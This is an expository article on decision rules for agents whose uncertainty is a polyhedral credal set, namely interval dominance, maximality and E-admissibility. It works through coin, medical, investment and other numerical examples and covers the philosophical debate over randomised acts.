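# Decision-Making with Polyhedral Credal Sets

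## What is a credal set, and why can an agent with one not simply maximise expected utility?

A credal set is a set of probability measures that represents an agent's uncertainty when the evidence does not single out one of them. It generalises the standard model of decision theory, in which an agent has exactly one probability measure (a prior) and chooses the option with the best average result under that measure. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use credal sets, usually under the name "imprecise probability". The easiest credal sets to compute with are polyhedral, which means they can be defined by finitely many linear constraints, such as "rain is at least as likely as snow".

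An agent with a credal set cannot simply maximise expected utility, because each option has an expected utility under each probability measure in the set, and the option with the highest expected utility may differ from one measure to another.

### States, acts and expectations

Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, introduces the subject with a medical example. A disease has two treatments, and how well each works depends on the patient's blood group. The *states* are the mutually exclusive ways the world may turn out, here the groups A, B, AB and O, and the agent does not know which is actual. A *utility* is a number that measures how good a result is for the agent. An *act* is an option, written as the list of its utilities, one for each state. If effectiveness serves as utility, treatment 1 is the act (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.1) and treatment 2 is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.8).

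The *expected utility* of an act is its average utility, with each state weighted by its probability. Suppose a blood test on eight people finds three in group A, two in B, one in AB and two in O, and the doctor uses these frequencies as probabilities. Treatment 1 then has an expected utility of 0.45 and treatment 2 has 0.4625, so a doctor who maximises expected utility gives treatment 2.

From here on, we assume that the act does not influence the state. The treatment example satisfies this assumption because a treatment does not change anyone's blood group. A student deciding whether to revise, with "pass" and "fail" as the states, would violate it, because revising changes the odds of passing.

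With a cheaper test that cannot distinguish A from B, the same eight people come out as five "A or B", one AB and two O. The probability of group A could then be anything from 0 to 5/8, with B making up the rest of the 5/8. The doctor's *credal set* is the set of all probability measures that these results do not rule out.

An act's *lower expectation* is its smallest expected utility over the credal set, and its *upper expectation* is the largest. (Much of the literature says lower and upper "prevision".) Treatment 1 scores lowest, 0.425, if all five people are in group A, and highest, 0.4875, if all five are in B. Treatment 2 has the same lower and upper expectations, but it scores 0.4875 if all five are in A and 0.425 if all five are in B. Treatment 2 is better when the probability of A is above 5/16 and treatment 1 is better when it is below, and the cheap test does not rule out either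 case.

Finding a lower expectation means solving a *linear program*, which maximises or minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Let a and b be the probabilities of groups A and B. For treatment 1, the program is to minimise 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.1125 subject to a + b = 5/8 and a, b ≥ 0. The constant 0.1125 is the fixed contribution of groups AB and O. The minimum is at a = 5/8 and b = 0.

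### A coin with an uncertain bias

A second example is even simpler, but it still distinguishes between most of the decision rules proposed for credal sets. It comes from *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018), a survey that first appeared in 2007. An agent must choose one of six acts before a coin toss, knowing only that the probability p of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Because there are only two states, the expected utility of each act is a straight line in p, so its lowest and highest values are at the two ends of the range.

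| Act | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Expected utility | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 + 4.4p | 0.932 | 2.78 |

No act in the table pays at least as much as another whichever way the coin lands, so the payoffs alone eliminate nothing. Which act has the highest expected utility depends on p:

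- below p = 0.4 it is act 2;
- between 0.4 and 2/3 it is act 3;
- above 2/3 it is act 1.

Neighbouring acts tie at the two crossing points. Acts 4, 5 and 6 never have the highest expected utility in the range, although act 6 would overtake act 1 if p could exceed 0.75.

So an agent must choose a single p before it can maximise expected utility, and the evidence does not help it choose. Two agents with identical information will take different acts if one settles on 0.39 and the other on 0.41. This matters even though acts 2 and 3 have nearly equal expected utility around p = 0.4, because the evidence also allows p = 0.70, where act 3 is worth 2.70 and act 2 only 1.20.

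Taking the middle of the range is less neutral than it looks, because the middle depends on whether the range is expressed in probabilities or odds. The midpoint of the probabilities is 0.49, which favours act 3. The odds against heads run from 18 to 7 down to 3 to 7, and their midpoint is 1.5 to 1, or p = 0.4, where acts 2 and 3 tie.

Troffaes concludes that maximising expected utility is a poor account of what is optimal when the probability is unknown in this way, but grants that nothing is wrong with it when the agent has enough information to determine the probability. Defenders of a single prior dispute the first claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), they attribute the lack of a precise number to limited computing power and limited insight into one's own beliefs, so an ideal agent would have one. Advocates of credal sets think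 that even an ideal reasoner may have no precise probability when its evidence is poor. The coin example alone does not settle this disagreement, but it does show that, under the orthodox approach, a number with no support in the evidence determines the choice.

In a 1999 conference paper, the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguished strict Bayesians from "quasi-Bayesians", who still require every chosen act to maximise expected utility under some probability distribution but let that distribution vary with the context of choice. Other rules for credal sets drop that requirement.

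### Polyhedral sets

Jansen and Rodemann (2026), in *Decision Making under Weakly Structured Information*, give the general form of a polyhedral credal set. Take finitely many states and finitely many functions f₁, …, fᵣ, each of which assigns a number to every state. For each function fix a lower bound aᵢ and an upper bound bᵢ. The credal set is then

M = { π : aᵢ ≤ E_π(fᵢ) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, r },

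where π ranges over all probability measures on the states and E_π(fᵢ) is the expectation of fᵢ under π. For the coin, one function suffices. It is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, its expectation is p, and its bounds are 0.28 and 0.70. For "rain is at least as likely as snow", the function is 1 on rain, −1 on snow and 0 on everything else. Its expectation is the probability of rain minus the probability of snow, and the lower bound is 0. (The upper bound can be 1, which excludes nothing.)

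Each bound is linear in the probabilities, so the distributions that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. Finitely many such bounds define a polyhedron if they are consistent. Because the probabilities must also sum to 1, the set's dimension is at most one less than the number of states, as *Errors bounds for finite approximations of coherent lower previsions on finite probability* (2016) notes. The coin has two states, so its set is a segment, which runs from p = 0.28 to p = 0.70.

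With three states, a credal set can be drawn inside an equilateral triangle with one corner for each state. Each point in the triangle represents a probability distribution. The probability of a state is the point's distance from the edge opposite that state's corner, divided by the triangle's height, so a corner represents certainty that its state is the actual one. A linear constraint on the probabilities is a straight line across the triangle that excludes the points on one side. A polyhedral credal set is the polygon that remains after all the constraints are applied.

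Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, uses a tossed soup can, which may land topside up ("heads"), on its side, or topside down ("tails"). Suppose the agent's only judgements are that heads has probability between 0.15 and 0.50, side between 0.25 and 0.60, and tails between 0.15 and 0.50. Three pairs of parallel lines cross the triangle and leave a hexagon. Its corners, or *vertices*, in the order heads, side, tails, are

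- (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), where heads is as likely as it can be;
- (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.60, 0.25), where side is;
- (0.15, 0.35, 0.50) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50), where tails is.

Every measure in the hexagon is a weighted average of these six vertices, so an act's lowest and highest expected utilities always occur at vertices and can be found by checking only those six measures.

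The same example shows why the general form uses expectations of functions, not just bounds on the probabilities of events. Suppose the credal set is instead the smaller triangle formed by every second vertex of the hexagon, (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), (0.15, 0.60, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The lowest and highest probabilities of heads, side and tails are the same as before. But an act that pays 1 if the can lands on its side, −1 if it lands on tails and 0 otherwise has an upper expectation of 0.45 over the hexagon and 0.35 over the triangle. A sure payment of 0.4 is therefore better than the act under every measure in the triangle, but not under every measure in the hexagon. An agent that recorded only a range for each event could not distinguish the two sets, although the difference can affect what it does.

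### Two readings of a set of choices

If a credal set does not single out a best act, a rule for choosing may have to return several. A *choice function* takes any finite menu of acts and returns those that are not rejected. Maximising expected utility under a fixed prior is already a choice function. At p = 0.5, it returns only act 3 from the menu of acts 1, 2 and 3 in the coin example. From the menu of acts 1 and 2 it returns both, since each has an expected utility of exactly 2. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) presents choice functions as a way to avoid a single answer that rests on possibly wrong assumptions. The decision maker sees which acts remain and can investigate further if there are too many.

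Jansen and Rodemann distinguish a strong and a weak interpretation of what it means for two acts to survive together. On the strong interpretation, the surviving acts are equally good and the agent is indifferent between them. On the weak one, the agent can neither dismiss the surviving acts nor compare them.

Acts 1 and 2 illustrate both. They have the same expected utility for an agent with the single prior p = 0.5. If the agent's credal set instead runs from p = 0.28 to p = 0.70, act 1's expected utility is 1.76 lower than act 2's at p = 0.28 and 1.60 higher at p = 0.70, and the evidence gives no basis for weighting one end against the other.

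An old behaviourist objection to this distinction is that the agent must eventually choose something, so whatever it chooses can count as what it prefers, or at least does not disprefer, and talk of incomparability adds nothing observable. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that uses small improvements to distinguish indifference from incomparability. If both payoffs of act 1 rise by 0.1, the agent with the prior p = 0.5 strictly prefers act 1, because any improvement breaks a tie. The agent with the credal set still cannot rank the acts, because at p = 0.28 the improved act 1 is worth 1.22 and act 2 is worth 2.88. The improvement would have to exceed 1.76 for act 1 to be better across the whole range. Indifference and incomparability therefore lead to different patterns of choice, even though a single choice from a single menu may not reveal which is present.

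An agent that considers two acts equally good can pick one at random and lose nothing in expectation, but if it cannot compare them, better evidence about p may allow it to. For instance, evidence that raised the lower bound on the probability of heads above 0.5 would give act 1 a higher expected utility than act 2 under every measure left in the set.

### Where credal sets came from

The statistician I. J. Good was an early advocate of something close to credal sets. In *Rational Decisions*, a lecture given to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published in 1952 and reprinted in 1992, Good summarised and generalised Abraham Wald's theory of statistical decisions. Troffaes cites Good and Levi for the idea of keeping the acts that are best under at least one admissible probability. Good thought people mostly supply inequalities ("this is more likely than that"), which confine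 a probability to an interval. He also pictured a "black box" inside the agent containing a precise probability function, to which the agent has only indirect access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, it is not entirely clear whether Good thought this function was real or just convenient for calculation.

Levi, who named credal sets, treated the set as the agent's actual state of belief in work that began in 1974 and reached its fullest form in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). On this view, the agent need not have a precise probability hidden behind the set. An agent may know its own mind perfectly well and still judge that a precise probability "would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

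Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment helps distinguish indeterminate belief from a precise but hidden probability. The urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would require red to be more probable than blue, and the second would require the reverse. No measure in the credal set fits both, so a hidden precise probability cannot explain the pattern, while indeterminate belief allows for it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because some experiments find the pattern to be rarer than its reputation suggests, and people may simply suspect that the bet is rigged.

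Levi also required the set to be *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, on the grounds that an agent torn between two probability measures should not rule out any compromise between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for this particular kind of compromise is underdeveloped. Convexity also causes a known problem with independence. Suppose the coin's bias is either 0.28 or 0.70 and the coin is tossed twice, with the tosses independent given the bias. The probability of two heads is then either 0.0784 or 0.49. The equal average of the two measures gives 0.49 for heads on each toss and 0.2842 for two heads, but independence would require 0.49 squared, which is 0.2401. Polyhedral sets have the same problem because linear constraints always define a convex set, so an agent that is sure of the independence but unsure of the bias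 cannot express exactly that with linear constraints on the two tosses.

The statistician Peter Walley brought the mathematics together in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), which did most to establish the field's name. He built on work by Cedric Smith and Peter Williams, who let an agent name separate buying and selling prices for a gamble, whereas Bruno de Finetti's older theory required a single price. On this approach, the lower expectation is the highest price at which the agent is committed to buy the gamble, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which it is committed to sell. For act 3 in the coin example, these prices are 2.28 and 2.70, and the agent is not committed to trade at any price between them.

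## Which acts can be rejected by comparing expected utilities across the set?

A credal set that does not single out a best act may still rule some acts out. In the coin example, where the probability p of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, act 4 has an expected utility of at most 2.30. Act 5 yields 2.35 for certain, so the agent has no reason to take act 4. Three rules for rejecting acts, interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility, all reject act 4 but disagree about acts 5 and 6.

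Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, pictures the credal set as a committee with one member for each probability measure, who values acts by their expected utility under that measure. Interval dominance rejects an act only if the highest value any member gives it is below the lowest value any member gives some rival. Maximality rejects an act if every member values the same rival more highly. E-admissibility rejects an act if no member ranks it first or tied for first.

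### Interval dominance

Let M be the credal set, and let L(X) and U(X) be the lower and upper expectations of an act X. Interval dominance keeps X if

U(X) ≥ L(Y) for every act Y on the menu.

The agent rejects X if the lowest expected utility of some rival exceeds the highest expected utility of X. Troffaes (2024) points out in *Decisions* that the agent only has to compare each act's highest expected utility with the highest lower expectation on the menu.

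On the coin, that figure is act 5's 2.35. Only act 4 has an upper expectation below it, so the other five acts survive.

Bradley also discusses a stricter rule, from the philosopher Henry Kyburg, that sometimes goes by the same name. It keeps an act only if its lower expectation is at least as high as every rival's upper expectation. In the coin example it would keep nothing, because even act 5's lower expectation of 2.35 is below act 2's upper expectation of 2.88.

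Interval dominance is easy to apply because it needs only each act's lower and upper expected utility. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use it to decide whether a language model should commit to one answer. They train several small add-ons to the same model, each of which gives its own probability for every candidate answer. The smallest and largest probabilities an answer receives are its lower and upper probabilities, which are also its lower and upper expected utilities if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The model commits if interval dominance rejects all but one answer, and otherwise presents all the answers that remain. On multiple-choice questions it committed 73–91% of the time, with 89–98% accuracy. When the researchers corrupted the context supplied with the questions, the commitment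 rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%.

### Maximality

Interval dominance misses something about act 6. Its expected utility runs from 0.932 to 2.78 and act 1's from 1.12 to 2.80, so the two intervals overlap almost completely. But the expected utility of act 1 minus that of act 6 is

4p − (−0.3 + 4.4p) = 0.3 − 0.4p,

which is positive whenever p is below 0.75. Since p is at most 0.70, act 1 is better under every measure in the credal set, by at least 0.02.

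The intervals don't show this because they omit which value of p produces each expected utility. To reject act 6 in favour of act 1, interval dominance requires act 1's expected utility at p = 0.28 to exceed act 6's at p = 0.70. But the coin has only one bias, and both acts do well when p is high and badly when it is low. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) makes the same criticism. Interval dominance, which the paper also calls "strong dominance", can evaluate an act and its rival under different probability measures, so the set of surviving acts is "arguably too large".

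Maximality uses the same measure for both acts. It keeps X if

for every act Y on the menu, there is a measure π in M with E_π(X) ≥ E_π(Y).

Equivalently, we can reject X if L(Y − X) > 0 for some Y, where Y − X is Y's utility minus X's in each state. Troffaes explains that if we read lower expectations as buying prices, as Walley does, a positive L(Y − X) means that the agent is disposed to pay to take Y instead of X. An agent holding act 6 would be willing to pay any price below 0.02 to swap it for act 1.

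In Denœux's example, an investor chooses among five stocks (the acts) under three economic scenarios (the states). The evidence constrains scenario 1 to a probability of at least 0.4 and scenario 3 to a probability between 0.1 and 0.4.

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 30.2 | 54.8 |
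| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 2.8 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 23 | 26.3 | 33.8 |

Denœux discards stock 5 because stock 1 never pays less and sometimes pays more. Among the other four, interval dominance rejects nothing, since every upper expectation is above the highest lower expectation, 30.2. Maximality rejects stocks 3 and 4 because stock 2's expectation is higher than theirs under every measure in the set, by at least 5.1 and 0.4 respectively. Stock 2 does not eliminate stock 1, whose expectation is 1.2 higher when the three probabilities are 0.6, 0 and 0.4.

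In the coin example, maximality rejects act 6 because of act 1. It also rejects act 4 because act 5 is better by at least 0.05. No other act eliminates act 4. Act 3 comes close, but at p = 0.28 it is worth 2.28 and act 4 is worth 2.30. Act 2 is better than act 4 for most of the range, but at p = 0.70 it is worth 1.20 and act 4 is worth 1.25.

Acts 1, 2 and 3 survive because each has the highest expected utility for some p in the range. Act 5 never does, so the agent has to check it against each rival in turn:

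| Rival | Act 5 is at least as good when |
|---|---|
| Act 1 | p ≤ 0.5875 |
| Act 2 | p ≥ 0.4125 |
| Act 3 | p ≤ 0.35 |
| Act 4 | p ≥ 0.26 (the whole range) |
| Act 6 | p ≤ 0.602 |

Each of these conditions holds for some value between 0.28 and 0.70, so no single act is better than act 5 throughout that range. Acts 1, 2, 3 and 5 are therefore maximal.

### E-admissibility

Which measures favor act 5 depends on the act it is compared with. At p = 0.30, act 5 is better than acts 1, 3, 4 and 6, but worse than act 2, which has an expected utility of 2.80. At p = 0.50, it is better than act 2, but worse than act 3, which has an expected utility of 2.50. Act 5 is at least as good as act 2 only when p is at least 0.4125, and at least as good as act 3 only when p is at most 0.35, so no measure makes it at least as good as both.

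E-admissibility requires one measure that supports the act against all its rivals. It keeps X if

there is a measure π in M with E_π(X) ≥ E_π(Y) for every act Y on the menu.

So it rejects act 5 and keeps acts 1, 2 and 3.

The conditions for maximality and E-admissibility contain the same inequality and differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". The order matters, just as "for every lock there is a key that opens it" is a weaker claim than "there is a key that opens every lock". The condition for interval dominance fits the same pattern when written with two measures, π and ρ.

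| Rule | Keeps act X if | Acts kept on the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | for every Y there are π and ρ in M with E_π(X) ≥ E_ρ(Y) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Maximality | for every Y there is a π in M with E_π(X) ≥ E_π(Y) | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| E-admissibility | there is a π in M with E_π(X) ≥ E_π(Y) for every Y | 1, 2, 3 |

The names vary between authors. Levi (1999, *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*) calls maximality "E-maximality" and traces the word "maximal" to Amartya Sen's work on social choice. Levi and Walley disagree about which of the two rules a rational agent should follow, so they also disagree about whether act 5 should be rejected.

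Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when the menu has only two acts, because the order of the quantifiers doesn't matter when each act has a single rival. Interval dominance can still differ from them. Given acts 1 and 6, it keeps both, while the other two rules keep only act 1.

Even on larger menus, maximality depends only on comparisons between pairs of acts, but E-admissibility does not. Act 5 is E-admissible on every two-act menu that pairs it with another act from the table, yet it is not E-admissible on the full menu. The verdicts on pairs are therefore not enough to determine which acts are E-admissible on a larger menu. Jansen and Rodemann prove this with a similar three-act example adapted from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues.

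E-admissibility also requires more care with the vertices of the credal set. For interval dominance and maximality the vertices are enough, because both rules use only lower and upper expectations. An E-admissible act, however, may be best only at measures between the vertices. Troffaes gives the example of a manager who thinks that demand will rise next year with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Profits, in thousands of pounds, serve as utilities:

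| Option | Demand rises | Demand stays the same | Expected profit at 0.5 | At 0.65 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy machinery | 440 | 260 | 350 | 377 | 404 |
| Use overtime | 420 | 300 | 360 | 378 | 396 |
| Do nothing | 370 | 370 | 370 | 370 | 370 |

Doing nothing is best at one vertex and buying machinery is best at the other. A manager who checked only the vertices would reject overtime, although it is best when the probability is between 7/12 and 2/3. All three options are E-admissible, and none of the three rules rejects any of them.

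### How the three rules are related

Every E-admissible act is maximal, and every maximal act survives interval dominance. Both proofs are short.

If X is E-admissible, then some measure π in M gives X at least as high an expected utility as every rival. X is maximal if, for each rival, some measure in M gives X at least as high an expected utility as that rival. This measure may differ from rival to rival, but π works for all of them, so X is maximal.

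Now suppose X is maximal, and take any rival Y. There is a measure π in M with E_π(X) ≥ E_π(Y). An upper expectation is never below the expectation under a particular measure, and a lower expectation is never above it, so

U(X) ≥ E_π(X) ≥ E_π(Y) ≥ L(Y).

So Y's lower expectation does not exceed X's upper expectation. Since this is true of every rival, X survives interval dominance.

Neither statement holds in reverse. Act 5 is maximal without being E-admissible, and act 6 survives interval dominance without being maximal.

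None of the rules can reject every act on a finite menu. Under any one measure in the credal set, at least one act has the highest expected utility. That act is E-admissible, so the other two rules don't reject it either.

*Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) recommends interval dominance as a first filter on large menus, since it needs fewer calculations than maximality and never removes a maximal act. Applying maximality after the filter gives the same result as applying it to the full menu, because every non-maximal act is worse under every measure than some maximal act, which is still on the menu. The filter also leaves the set of E-admissible acts unchanged, because it removes only acts that are not best under any measure.

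### Narrower and wider credal sets

If an agent gains evidence that rules out some of the measures in its credal set, none of the three rules will bring back an act that it had rejected from the same menu. For each rule, the reason lies in the definition:

- Under interval dominance, removing measures can only raise a lower expectation or leave it alone, and can only reduce an upper expectation or leave it alone. If L(Y) was greater than U(X), it still is.
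- Under maximality, a rival that was better than X under every measure in the larger set is better under every measure in the smaller one. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves the corresponding result for "at least as good as".
- Under E-admissibility, a measure in the smaller set that supports X against all its rivals is also in the larger set. So if X is E-admissible with the smaller set, it already was with the larger one.

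On the coin, the menu of survivors shrinks as the range of p narrows:

| Range of p | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| 0.28 to 0.70 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.36 to 0.60 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| exactly 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, the credal set has only one member. The lower and upper expectations of an act both equal its expected utility under that measure, and there is only one measure under which an act could be optimal. All three conditions therefore require the act to have the highest expected utility, so an agent with a precise probability who follows any of the three rules will choose as the orthodox theory recommends.

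Conversely, adding measures to a credal set can only add acts to the choice or leave it unchanged. For the language models above, the credal set depends on how many add-ons the researchers train. Manchingal and colleagues note that another add-on can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so the numbers of surviving answers are comparable only between ensembles of the same size. Otherwise, a longer list of answers may be due to a larger ensemble rather than a harder question.

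These results depend on rejecting an act only when a rival is strictly better under every measure. Bradley prefers a version of maximality that also rejects an act if a rival is at least as good under every measure and strictly better under some. Suppose the agent must choose between act 1 and a sure payment of 2.80, with p between 0.28 and 0.70. Act 1 is worth 2.80 at p = 0.70 and less at every other value in that range, so Bradley's version rejects it, while the three rules above keep it. If the agent then learns that p is exactly 0.70, the two acts tie, and Bradley's version permits act 1 even though it rejected that act before the new evidence.

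### Acts that are worse state by state

An agent can reject some acts without using probabilities. If Y gives at least as much utility as X in every state and more in at least one, there seems to be no reason to choose X. Troffaes's 2007 survey removes every act dominated in this way from the menu before applying any of the three rules. Schervish and colleagues note that Walley instead includes the requirement that an act not be dominated in the definition of maximality. On a finite menu, the two approaches give the same result. The removal does not depend on the credal set, so the results about narrower and wider credal sets still hold.

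The removal affects the investor example but not the coin example. Stock 5 pays 2 less than stock 1 in scenario 1, 5 less in scenario 2 and the same in scenario 3. Interval dominance alone would keep stock 5, because its upper expectation of 33.8 exceeds the highest lower expectation, 30.2. Maximality and E-admissibility reject it even without the removal, because scenario 1 has a probability of at least 0.4, so stock 1 has a higher expectation under every measure.

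For maximality and E-admissibility, removing a weakly dominated act first matters only if the credal set contains a measure that gives zero probability to every state in which that act and the one that dominates it differ. The two acts tie under such a measure, and a tie can be enough to keep the worse one admissible. Bradley gives the example of a coin whose bias is completely unknown to the agent, so that the probability of heads, p, can be anything from 0 to 1. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet never pays more than the first and will often pay less, yet both are worth nothing if p = 0 and £1 if p = 1. The second bet is therefore E-admissible unless the agent removes it first.

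Suppose the second bet also pays a penny whatever happens. It now pays more than the first bet if the next toss lands tails, so it can no longer be removed for being worse state by state. At p = 0.5, the first bet is worth 50 pence and the second about one penny. But the second is still slightly better when p is below about 0.01 or above about 0.999, so all three rules keep it. Bradley calls such acts "almost dominated" and regrets that maximality cannot exclude them, but E-admissibility cannot exclude them either. If p is restricted to between 0.28 and 0.70, the first bet is better under every measure, so both maximality and E-admissibility reject the second, with or without the penny.

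## Should an act be kept if no single probability in the set favours it?

In the coin example, no probability in the credal set makes act 5 the best act, so E-admissibility rejects it, but maximality keeps it. Maximality, which is Walley's rule, lets an agent choose such an act. Levi and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld think the agent should not. The disagreement is unresolved, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists both rules among the principal candidates for acting on a credal set.

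### Two bets and a sure payment

Jansen and Rodemann adapt the standard example from Schervish and colleagues. There are two states, and the probability p of the first lies between 0.3 and 0.8.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

C is at least as good as A when p is at most 0.4, and at least as good as B when p is at least 0.6. Each condition holds for some p in the credal set, so C is maximal. But no p satisfies both. The better of A and B is worth at least 5 at every p, so C is always worth at least 1 less than the best act. Maximality therefore keeps all three acts, while E-admissibility keeps only A and B.

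An agent can defend choosing C over A alone by pointing out that p might be 0.35, and over B alone by pointing out that p might be 0.7. When all three acts are available, it would need both defences at once, but p cannot have both values. Schervish and colleagues note that the statistician Leonard Savage defended a precursor of E-admissibility in 1954, in a discussion of how groups should decide.

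A common test of rationality, whether an agent can be led into a sure loss, does not distinguish the two rules. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under either rule, an agent who accepts the bets its rule strictly favours over not betting will never accept a package of bets that loses money in every state. Such a package has negative expected utility under any measure in the credal set, so at least one of its bets does too, and the agent would not have accepted that bet. The test only involves choices between betting and not betting, and the rules agree on menus of two acts.

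### The argument from randomised acts

In a *randomised act*, the agent picks among other acts with fixed, known chances. Its utility in each state is the average of those acts' utilities, weighted by the chances. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the expected utility is 5 in both states, which is better than C whatever p is.

The same thing happens to act 5, which pays 2.35 for certain. Troffaes considers a randomised act that picks act 2 with chance 0.2 and act 3 with chance 0.8:

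- if the coin lands heads, it yields 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.40;
- if the coin lands tails, it yields 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.40.

The mixture is better than act 5 by 0.05 in both states, so Troffaes suggests that perhaps act 5 should not count as optimal. Any mixture that picks act 2 with a chance between about 0.12 and 0.23, and act 3 otherwise, is better than act 5 for every p from 0.28 to 0.70.

No randomised act can do this to an E-admissible act. Suppose X has the highest expected utility on the menu under some measure π in the credal set, and take a mixture that picks acts Y₁, …, Yₙ from the menu with chances λ₁, …, λₙ. Then

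E_π(mixture) = λ₁E_π(Y₁) + … + λₙE_π(Yₙ) ≤ (λ₁ + … + λₙ)E_π(X) = E_π(X),

so the mixture is not better than X under π.

The converse also holds on a finite menu if the credal set is convex and closed, as polyhedral sets are. If X is not E-admissible, some mixture of the E-admissible acts is better than X under every measure in the set. Schervish and colleagues prove this by separating two convex sets with a hyperplane, but von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a shorter proof.

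If an act X is not best under any measure in the credal set, some randomised act is better than X under every measure in the set. The proof uses a game in which a player picks a randomised act, an opponent picks a measure from the set, and the player wins the randomised act's expected utility minus that of X. If the player sees the measure first, it can always win a positive amount, because X is not best. Since the credal set is closed, the player's best win has a minimum above zero across the measures. By the minimax theorem, the player can guarantee that minimum with a randomised act chosen first, whatever measure the opponent then picks.

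The best alternative to act 5 always beats it by at least 0.05. The margin is smallest at p = 0.4, where acts 2 and 3 tie at 2.40, the same amount that Troffaes's mixture guarantees. For act C, the smallest margin is 1, at p = 0.5.

Walley showed in 1991 that the two rules coincide once the menu includes every randomised act. Maximality then rejects act 5 by comparing it with the mixture.

The agent still can't randomise freely among the surviving acts. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proves that a randomised act is E-admissible exactly when all the acts it might pick are best under a single measure in the set. In the coin example, mixtures of acts 2 and 3 are E-admissible because both acts are best at p = 0.4, and so are mixtures of acts 1 and 3, which are both best at p = 2/3. Mixtures of acts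 1 and 2 are not. A fair toss between those two averages only 2 in each state, which is worse than act 5.

### Why should unavailable acts matter?

Bradley, who prefers maximality, asks why an agent choosing from one menu should care that an act would fail on a larger one. If the agent can randomise, the mixtures are already on its menu and maximality alone rejects act 5. If it can't, then by this argument the agent should reject act 5 because of an alternative it doesn't have.

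Some agents can't randomise. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers only deterministic policies, on the grounds that the strategies in health-economic models are discrete and often impossible to randomise, though it acknowledges that this is a modelling choice. For example, a health service that must adopt one screening programme for the whole country may have no acceptable way to choose it at random.

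So the randomisation argument does not refute maximality on a menu without mixtures, but it does show that C and act 5 have an odd status there. Schervish and colleagues point to a related oddity. If two acts are not E-admissible, a mixture of them added to the menu is not E-admissible either. Maximality lacks this property. Suppose the menu contains A and B, plus two acts that pay 1 less in each state, (9, −1) and (−1, 9). Maximality rejects both of these. But a fair toss between them yields 4 in each state, exactly like C, so maximality keeps the toss if someone adds it to the menu. The agent might therefore accept the toss but would refuse either act it could select.

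A defender of maximality can reply that an agent able to toss a coin between the two inferior acts can presumably also toss one between A and B. That toss yields 5 in each state and eliminates the toss between the inferior acts. This reply seems right, and it limits the oddity to menus that offer the worse toss without the better one.

Bradley also has a complaint about E-admissibility. If an agent would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, it seems that steak should remain acceptable when all three are available. E-admissibility violates this principle. It permits C alongside A and alongside B, but not alongside both. (The principle is one of several that distinguish the rules, and De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives a full set of conditions for each.)

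How much this matters depends on why the agent accepted C on the smaller menus. We tend to imagine that the diner likes steak at least as much as the fish and the chicken. But the agent relied on a low p to accept C in one case and a high p in the other, so a defender of E-admissibility can say that the two verdicts need not carry over to the larger menu.

Bradley holds that an agent should at least respect the comparisons on which every measure in the credal set agrees, and that all the rules that go further have some flaw. Bradley does not claim that every maximal act is a good choice, which makes keeping act 5 easier to accept, because it means only that the act has not been ruled out. The view also allows that a good reason for rejecting act 5 could come from something other than a pairwise comparison.

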